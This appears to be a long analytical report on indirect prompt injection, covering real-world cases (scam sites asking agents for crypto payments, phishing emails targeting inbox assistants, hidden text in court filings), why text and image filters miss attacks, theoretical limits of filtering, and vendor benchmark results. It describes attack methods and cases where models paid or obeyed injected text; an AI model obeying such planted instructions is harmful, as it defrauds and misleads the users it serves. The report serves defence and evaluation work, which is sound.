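In April 2026, Google reported its own search of Common Crawl for injected instructions. Its researchers matched phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and then checked the results by hand. Much of what they found was harmless, such as notes asking for extra context in a summary and pranks that change an assistant's tone. Other sites tried to get assistants to recommend a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One lured agents to a page that never finishes loading.

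Google found only a few attempts to steal data or destroy files, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. It did not see significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 cases of attempted theft, which is consistent with Google's results. But both teams used the same archive, so their findings are weaker evidence than results from two independent samples.

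Google also reports that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could mean a handful of new pages or thousands.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that discovered LANDFALL, draws on data from the company's security products and describes 12 cases. They range from a blog with an instruction to repeat one word five million times to pages with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 or delete a server's files. Unit 42 writes that attackers are now actively weaponising the technique. That description fits some of the cases, but hardly fits the blog or a spa that wanted only good reviews.

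The most elaborate case was a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its author made 24 attempts to get an AI ad-review system to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of such a system but also says it knows of no confirmed success against one in use, so this was an attempted bypass.

Plainly visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 38%, but fewer than 2% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' larger sample were confirmed as visible. The difference probably comes from where each team looked, since more than half of the larger sample was in HTTP headers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's scan and one by the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten cases the company found on live sites by matching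 phrases.

### Websites that ask AI agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns aimed at agents. The first used a site disguised as documentation for a Python software library. Its operator had filled the page with keywords to raise its search ranking, so that an agent with a coding problem might find it. Hidden text and metadata presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error, with a link for card payments and code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. The buyer received a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site could defraud them too. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site.

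Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at stake. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler measured the effect on its own test agent, though it calls this "measurable real-world impact".

The wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none was for the small amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the payments may come from earlier scams. There could still be victims, because card payments would not appear in the wallet. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the operator kept the price low to stay under fraud alerts and agents' spending limits.

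OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim of losses. Incident counts based on such databases would include a theft that nobody has shown to have happened.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text presented the fake site as the official one and included instructions for models to rank it first. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

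Adding up the companies' cases would count some twice. A site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

### Phishing emails with two readers

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Barracuda in October 2026, that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant with the same message. The sample looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, which is hard for mail scanners to open, and gave the password in the text. If the recipient ignored the email, a hidden instruction could make the assistant describe it as genuine or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

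An assistant with no special permissions can still do harm this way by writing a misleading sentence that a person trusts. Barracuda did not say how many people received the emails, and it described no case in which an assistant complied. It says it often sees four hiding methods, all forms of text: HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters.

### Injection tools for sale

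In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing injection tools. Its research was the basis for news reports in August, such as Underhill (2026), *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint found subscriptions advertised from about $150 a month for products that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. According to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, Proofpoint saw sellers refining the tools on closed forums, where discussion had moved beyond theory.

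Proofpoint describes the techniques as "still experimental". Sellers also have reason to exaggerate, and some forum offers are scams that target buyers. Sophos, another security company that monitors these forums, has seen more offers to hire AI specialists since the start of 2026, but reports that only a limited number of criminals have built generative AI into their toolkits.

### Hidden text in court filings

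In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a filing, in tiny white letters on a white background. They directed any AI system that reviewed the document to favour his side. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, he wanted to revive a motion the court had already denied. The court's decision in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* is dated 6 August.

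Judge Walter Spader's court found the text because the filings seemed to have extra white space, 404 Media reports. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, notes that no AI tool or security system detected it. The court withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. In the passage 404 Media quotes, the court refers only to software that "potentially processes" the text, so it is unclear whether any model read the filing.

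*Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (Paganini, 2026) suggests that the case it describes may be the first documented injection aimed at a US court. A Brazilian court had earlier fined two lawyers for the same trick, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The law firm Ifrah Law writes that both courts caught the text before it could affect the outcome.

### How many cases used images

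| Source | Attempts found | Evidence that they worked | Sells security products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | 1.6% of laboratory runs | No |
| Google | Number not given | None | Yes |
| Unit 42 | 12 described cases | None | Yes |
| Zscaler | 2 campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid in a test, and 2 accepted a fake site | Yes |
| Barracuda, reported by Mascellino | 1 campaign, size not given | None | Yes |
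| Connecticut court | One litigant's filings | None | No |

None of these cases involved an instruction in the pixels of an image file. The closest case was on the page for military glasses, where one of the 24 attempts used a script to draw the words on a canvas, an area of a web page that holds pixels rather than text. Khodayari and colleagues found one injection in an image tag, which is part of the page's code, not the picture. Underhill mentions alt text, which is a written description attached to an image and also not part of its pixels.

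The count of zero is weak evidence of how often people plant instructions in pictures, because Khodayari and colleagues' method can't detect them. They acknowledge that it may therefore understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. Common Crawl mostly stores the code of pages, so anyone checking would have to download the pictures and run text recognition on them.

There is also reason to expect few such cases on the sampled sites, because someone who controls a page can easily hide text in its code, and nearly every agent reads text. Images are more useful to an attacker who can't edit a page but can upload a photograph to it, for example on a marketplace or social network, and Common Crawl contains very little from social networks.

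## Why input filters miss these inputs

When an attacker uploads a photograph to a marketplace, most of the checks applied by the site and the inference endpoint deal with file formats, sizes, link addresses or typed words. A hostile image can pass them for four reasons. The filter may examine a different version of the input from the one the decoder or the model uses. A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. A harmful file can be valid, or unlike anything analysts have seen. And the same sentence can be an attack in one conversation and an ordinary request in another. Operators can fix much of the first problem by moving the check, but the other three are harder to fix.

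### Filters that examine a different version of the input

vLLM's link checks failed because two libraries parsed one address differently, and Trail of Bits' pictures revealed their instructions only after a product had shrunk them. A simpler mismatch occurs when the filter reads only text and the model also reads pictures.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, first as typed text and then as text in an image.

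| Filter | What it reads | Blocked when typed | Blocked when in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The two text filters also blocked none of 200 harmless requests shown as images, because the test software drops the image before calling them. Ordinary test results easily hide this, which should worry operators. With InternVL3-8B behind the filter, the whole system refused 100 of the image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with a text filter. GuardReasoner-VL made 99 of its 100 refusals, while the text filter made none of its 91 because the model refused those requests by itself. Attacks on Pixtral-12B, which refuses fewer requests by itself, succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with the text filters, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

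These were harmful requests, not injections, so GuardReasoner-VL might do worse against an instruction that breaks no content rule.

Text recognition can extract the words from an image so that a text filter can check them, but an adversarial perturbation contains no words to extract. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* points out that pictures can also convey meaning without words. Rijo reports that when researchers changed only a product's picture, the rate at which shopping agents chose that product rose from 10% to 77%. This isn't clearly an injection, since good pictures sell products to people too, but a filter on the page's text would have detected no change.

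A multimodal classifier receives the pixels, so it covers more cases. But it also has an image encoder, which a perturbation may mislead. Checking the final resized image ensures that the filter and the model receive the same pixels. That check can only run after the server has decoded the file, which is too late to protect the decoder, so the server also needs a check before decoding.

An attack can also be in a file's text while the page image looks normal. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF. The page showed five numbered questions, but the text that software extracts from the file included a sixth. Both assistants solved it and noted that it was not on the visible page. Neither added a sixth answer when given a clean copy. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the test shows that this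 can happen but not how often. A filter that examined only images of the pages would have missed the extra question.

### No boundary between instructions and data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, disputes the comparison that gave prompt injection its name. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it.

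Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. A carelessly written program puts whatever the visitor types between single quotation marks in a line of SQL, the database's command language, and sends the line to the database. If a visitor types "O'Brien", the lookup fails because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. In an SQL injection, an attacker exploits the same mistake on purpose.

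A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it uses the surname, and then treats the surname only as a value to compare. No surname can change the command, so nobody has to recognise a malicious one.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. David C writes that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Labels, training and detectors all add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI wrote the same month that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

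David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Ravia described EchoLeak in similar terms. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will remain confusable, so designers should limit what it can do and avoid using one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

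Experiments suggest that models have a learned tendency rather than a real boundary, which would lead them to treat all text from an untrusted source the same way. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found models between 2 and 300 times less likely to follow instructions in an image than the same instructions as text, even though they could read the image perfectly. It attributes this to training, because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with text.

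That is reassuring about images on average, but they protect better against some commands than others, unlike a parameterised query, which protects equally well whatever value is entered. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 191 documents, both as text and as page images. The injected commands told the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format or replace the answer altogether. Using images made every model less likely to obey the first two kinds of command, but Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 78% of the commands to replace its answer. Models often transcribed a command correctly and identified it as a command without carrying it out, and they obeyed more often when the user had authorised it.

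Software around the model can sometimes supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) describes a document that led an agent to downgrade a security configuration in 40 of 40 runs. A released injection detector scored the document about 0, compared with 1 for an obvious attack. Marking the untrusted text stopped 15 of the 40 downgrades, and a proxy that separated instructions from data stopped all of them. This result comes from one set-up and one document, but it supports David C's view that the boundary is what matters.

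### Harmful files that match no signature

A new decoder exploit has no antivirus signature, because analysts have not yet examined it. The six known LANDFALL images are a good test because someone had uploaded them by February 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Unit 42, which found the files that August, calls them "previously undetected". According to Google Project Zero (2025), Google's threat analysts learned of them through a lead from Meta. Unit 42 has since published digital fingerprints that let scanners recognise these six files, but they won't help against a different exploit.

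The LANDFALL files were malformed, and a strict format check might have rejected them. But such a check has to parse the same complicated format as the decoder and can have bugs too. Other harmful files are valid, such as a huge single-colour image that can exhaust a server's memory. A limit on the number of pixels stops that image more reliably than any signature.

Lists of forbidden phrases have the same weakness as file signatures. David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) tested a Protect AI detector that was trained on injections typed by users. Against injections in documents, it worked only on those with one familiar kind of wording. *Nothing Breaks* tested a policy that instead described forbidden behaviour in general terms. The policy prevented all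 five strategies it listed in 200 runs, but a harm missing from the list still occurred in 23 of 40 runs.

### Sentences whose meaning depends on context

A security trainer might photograph a slide that quotes an injection and ask a model to translate it. Because the words on the slide are the same as in a real attack, a filter that receives only the slide can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting malicious inputs to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks.

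Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured the effect of missing context with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in only one version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act. The researchers scored two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector by how often each rated the email with the claim as more suspicious than one without. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

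The test was almost impossible by design, because a claim of authority may be true and the detectors received nothing that could confirm it. They might have done better if they could have compared the email with the user's request. But even a model that has the request can misjudge it, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it replied to about half of the emails after the user had asked only for a summary or similar read-only help.

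Without context, a detector tends to rely on words that are common in attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one such word to harmless input raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words did not. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ, a way of training models to resist injection, on harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" and "override". The model refused about 70% of them, including a guide to ignoring spaces when comparing two versions of a file. The test had only 61 samples, though, and other systems do far better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several safety filters on harmless prompts containing typical attack words. Two filters flagged none, while the worst flagged 10.6% of the prompts with three such words. So heavy dependence on trigger words is common and avoidable, but avoiding it does not enable a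 filter to determine whether a claim in an email is true.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose an endpoint receives a million images, of which 10 are hostile, and its filter catches 99% of hostile images but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 hostile images caught

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1% of alarms are real

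The rate of 10 in a million is an assumption, but it is close to the 8 pages per million on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections. An endpoint under deliberate attack would receive more.

| Harmless images wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.22% | 2,200 | 0.4% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* reports false-positive rates of up to 0.22% for documents similar to a detector's training data. Even at 0.22%, the example would produce more than 200 false alarms for each real one.

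How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged image. A chat service for holiday photographs might reject all 10,000 and accept some annoyed users, but a hospital could not discard one scan in a hundred. A person who spent a minute on each flagged image would need about 167 hours to review them all and would find 10 attacks. A second filter with the same error rate could reduce the false alarms to about 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. Two filters that react to the same words would share many mistakes.

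Accuracy can hide the problem. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the million images. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in data from a public contest to attack an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the entries fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right more than 99% of the time.

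Researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The filter in the example would score 0.99 on a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless images, but about 0.002 on the million images. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 that wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts related to security. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the detector would presumably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, except at a company whose customers routinely write about security.

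### Theoretical limits of filtering

Several mathematical results from 2025 and 2026 concern whether a perfect filter is possible. Each covers only a particular kind of filter, so the results are easy to overstate.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. If a harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can recover it, but a much faster filter can't detect it. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model will solve the puzzle and follow the instruction.

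The difference in speed is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation. The obedient model is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues constructed it for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They nevertheless conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. The theorem supports the weaker claim that some possible models can't be protected this way, and it does not show that any released model is one of them.

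*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites inputs instead of rejecting them cannot have three properties together: similar inputs lead to similar rewrites, safe inputs stay unchanged, and every result is safe. To see why, suppose every input has a danger score from 0 to 1 and is safe if the score is below 0.5. The defence must leave inputs with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it treats similar inputs similarly, it must also leave unchanged the input they approach, which scores 0.5 and is therefore unsafe.

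An input exactly on the boundary may do little harm, so Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions about how steeply danger rises beyond the boundary to show that clearly unsafe inputs also get through. They also state that the theorem does not cover filters that reject inputs or check outputs. Most filters in front of inference endpoints reject inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does apply to decisions to accept or reject. Imagine two situations that look identical to an agent. In one, a manager really has approved a payment, and in the other an attacker has forged the approval. The agent must act with the same probability *q* in both:

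chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − *q*

chance of carrying out the forged one = *q*

If the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, its two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A digital signature or a call to the manager would let it tell them apart. The theorem does not prove that such pairs of situations exist for every agent, so the "always" in the paper's title is stronger than the proof supports.

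*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a filter on a model's output can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if the rule it enforces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output breaks the rule. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because a program may run for any length of time before deleting one.

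The theorem assumes that the model can produce text of any length. Real endpoints limit length, and for any fixed limit a perfect filter exists in principle, although it may be impractical to build. Amer and colleagues also point out that their result sets no minimum average error, so a filter could still be right nearly all the time.

The same paper proves that a perfect safeguard is possible when a program attempts an action. A monitor can stop a program from deleting a file at that moment, even though it can't predict whether the program will try. The monitor has to observe every action and be able to block it, and someone has to specify the harmful actions in advance.

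*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a related result for agents. If a monitor blocks every tool that an injection could call, from the moment the agent first reads untrusted content, the injection can do no harm, whatever the agent was planning. The basic proof covers injections that make a single call. Injected programs also require a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. This defence works for both text and images because no filter has to recognise the attack. However, an agent that has read an untrusted web page can't use the blocked tools for the rest of the task, even when its user wants it to send an email about the page.

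## How defences perform when tested

Operators can still limit the damage when a filter misses a hostile image. For the serving software, this takes ordinary security engineering. The vulnerability records list the release or setting that fixes each flaw but don't show how many attacks a defence would stop, so operators have to judge most of these defences from how the flaws work. Developers publish measurements of their models' defences, but the results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

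### Protecting the serving software

Installing a new release removes flaws that the developers have found and fixed, but it has to happen quickly. Someone attacked Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy about 12.5 hours after GitHub listed the flaw. If an operator updates once a week, at a time unrelated to the listing, the chance that the update falls within those hours is only

12.5 ÷ (7 × 24) ≈ 7%

Companies that get their serving software inside another vendor's product may wait months longer for fixes. Even companies that update quickly can remain exposed, because vLLM's first fixes to its embedding and link checks were incomplete.

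Requiring a key keeps strangers away from the decoder and the code that fetches links, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from sending a hostile file, or from unknowingly passing one on from the web. The server also has to check the key before it does anything else, which one vLLM route failed to do. An operator can put a separate program in front of the server to check keys and forward only the requests that customers need. That program can have bugs too, as NEAR AI's proxy did, so administrative functions still need their own password. Confidential computing does not replace these checks, because the attacker at NEAR AI controlled software inside the protected area.

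An operator can limit the damage from undiscovered decoder flaws by running the decoder in a separate process with no network connection, no passwords or keys, and a fixed memory limit. A file that takes over the decoder or uses up its memory then affects only that process, and the server can restart the process if it runs out of memory. The process should return plain pixels, so that the server has almost nothing to parse. For a 448 by 448 pixel picture, the server expects exactly 602,112 bytes and can reject any other length. If one process handles many users' files, a hostile file could still let an attacker read or alter the next user's picture. The strictest version therefore starts a fresh process for every request, which is slower.

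Re-encoding means decoding an uploaded picture and saving the pixels as a new file. The new file leaves out anything hidden after the original picture data, and the operator's own software determines its structure. If the re-encoder also applies the orientation tag and fills in transparent areas, people and the model see the same picture. JPEG compression can weaken an adversarial perturbation, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests, but a sentence written plainly in the picture stays legible.

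The re-encoder has to decode the hostile file, so it needs the same isolation as the server's decoder. Without it, an attacker can bypass a sandbox elsewhere in the system, as happened with Apple's iMessage. Apple added a sandbox for incoming messages in 2020. In December 2021, Google Project Zero described how NSO Group had got around it with a file disguised as an animated GIF. A program outside the sandbox decoded the file while trying to make a copy that would loop.

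Size limits have to count pixels as well as bytes. With a cap of 25 million pixels, each decoded picture takes at most 75 megabytes:

25,000,000 × 3 = 75,000,000 bytes

A request with 32 such pictures would still take 2.4 gigabytes, so the operator must also cap the number of pictures, video frames and simultaneous requests. The server must enforce each limit before it allocates the memory, and no single model's code should be able to change the limits. Accepting fewer input formats reduces the amount of decoding code that outsiders can reach. A server that accepts only JPEG and PNG files never runs a video decoder on a customer's upload, and one that refuses precomputed embeddings avoids flaws in the code that reads them.

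OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through `MediaConnector` class* gives the allowlist of domains as the fix for linked media. Network limits on outgoing traffic cover links that get past the allowlist, but they are hard to write for a server that also makes its own internal requests. One solution is to fetch all customers' links with a separate downloader that can contact the public web but no internal address. If the model server then has no route to the public web, an intruder who takes it over will also find it harder to send stolen data out.

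The table pairs some of the recorded flaws with defences that could have limited them before a patch existed. The pairings are based on how the flaws work, not on tests.

| Flaw | Defence |
|---|---|
| Video-decoder overflow in vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | Isolated decoding, or refusing video |
| Malformed embeddings in vLLM (CVE-2025-62164) | Refusing embeddings from clients |
| Very large images in vLLM (CVE-2026-116177) | A pixel limit enforced outside the server |
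| Links that vLLM's check misread (CVE-2026-24779, CVE-2026-25960) | Restricted outgoing traffic |
| Open SGLang function at NEAR AI | An administrator password |

None of these defences changes how a model responds to a valid picture with an instruction written in it.

### Training, marking and classifying

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this "model hardening". It used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, and trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The company reports that attacks succeeded much less often after this training, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

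SecurityWeek reports results for one attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The attacker tries several instructions on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones until one works, all without access to the model's internals. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement, but a defence that fails more than half the time can't protect a mailbox by itself. Differences between the two model generations other than the hardening may also explain part of the improvement.

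Google DeepMind's full account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), also evaluates other defences. According to SecurityBrief UK, methods from the wider research community greatly reduced the success of simple attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones.

Marking untrusted content requires no training. Microsoft researchers proposed a version called spotlighting in 2024. The software alters untrusted text throughout, for example by putting a special character between the words, and the developer instructs the model in the prompt never to obey text in that form. In the researchers' tests on OpenAI's GPT models, the attack success rate fell from more than 50% to less than 2%. But in *Nothing Breaks*, marking stopped only 15 of 40 harmful changes, so its effectiveness depends on the attack and the model.

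Marking works less well for images. Software can't insert a character between the words in an image unless it first extracts the text. It can label the whole image as untrusted, but the model then has to apply that label to any text it reads in the image.

Classifiers can check a model's inputs or the actions it tries to take, and Anthropic does both in Claude Code. Its "probes" inspect tool results for injected instructions, and another classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Checking actions is especially useful against malicious images, because a dangerous action looks the same whether the instruction came from text or an image. A classifier that checks inputs has to be able to read images, as the comparison between GuardReasoner-VL and the text filters showed.

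Google uses content classifiers in Gemini too, and it removes suspicious links from the model's answers. Removing links can block the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but it doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

### Results in the developers' system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, reports how the company tested the model and includes detailed injection results from Gray Swan. Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause irreversible harm, such as by stealing data or making a payment. The attacks came from public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that transferred well between models.

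| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection probes, while the other developers' models ran on public endpoints that may have had extra safeguards, so the set-up doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. The choice of attacks might explain some of it. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks suit those models best. But typed attacks transfer between models of the same family, so a model could still score badly because contestants had attacked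 its predecessor.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it controlled a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Agents that control a graphical interface usually work from screenshots, so the 4.1% figure is the closest of the three to a result for images. It is only an indirect measure because the results are grouped by the agent's task, not by whether the malicious instruction was in text or an image.

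The benchmark's figures also go out of date quickly. In July, Opus 5's rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The best rival then was Muse Spark at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. By September, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active during the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

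Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its card. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became more vulnerable to instructions in text that users paste in. People often paste in emails and documents that someone else wrote. Uploaded pictures also arrive in the user's turn, so the same weakness might affect them, but confirming that would take a separate test.

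OpenAI updated its injection results for GPT-5.6 on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to carry out attacks, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's rates, which measure success within 15 attempts. They also don't separate images from other content.

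On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Passing injection tests does not establish this either. The figures above do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were newer models as of early December 2026.

### Why the number of attempts matters

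A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%

At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula with Gray Swan's results for an older model at three numbers of attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

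| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula's estimate is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100. As with Claude Opus 4.6, this is probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The estimate can also be too low if the attacker learns from each failure.

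An attacker doesn't have to aim every attempt at the same person. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox's agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

A malicious picture on a busy marketplace could reach many agents. An operator can block an account after several failed attacks, but that does little when each attempt reaches a different user's agent.

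### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that defences that do well on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Anthropic cites their work in its Fable 5.1 card and includes results from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks with experience. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The results below are for models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

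| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped most individual attempts. For Opus 5, they cut the attack success rate to about a seventh of what it was without them, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 27 to 11. Probes therefore help more against an attacker who tries once than against one who can keep trying.

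Fable 5.1 did far worse than Sonnet 5 because of a different safeguard, a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Of the requests that got a valid response, the classifier had sent 95% to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore mainly a result for Opus 4.8, though it is also what a customer without the probes would have experienced. The 369 requests are not a fair sample of what Fable 5.1 can withstand, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

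Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers have. Anthropic's browser tests are easier for newer models in one respect, because they reuse attacks from tests on Claude Opus 4.7. A low attack success rate on them is therefore weaker evidence that a newer model would resist an attacker who targets it.

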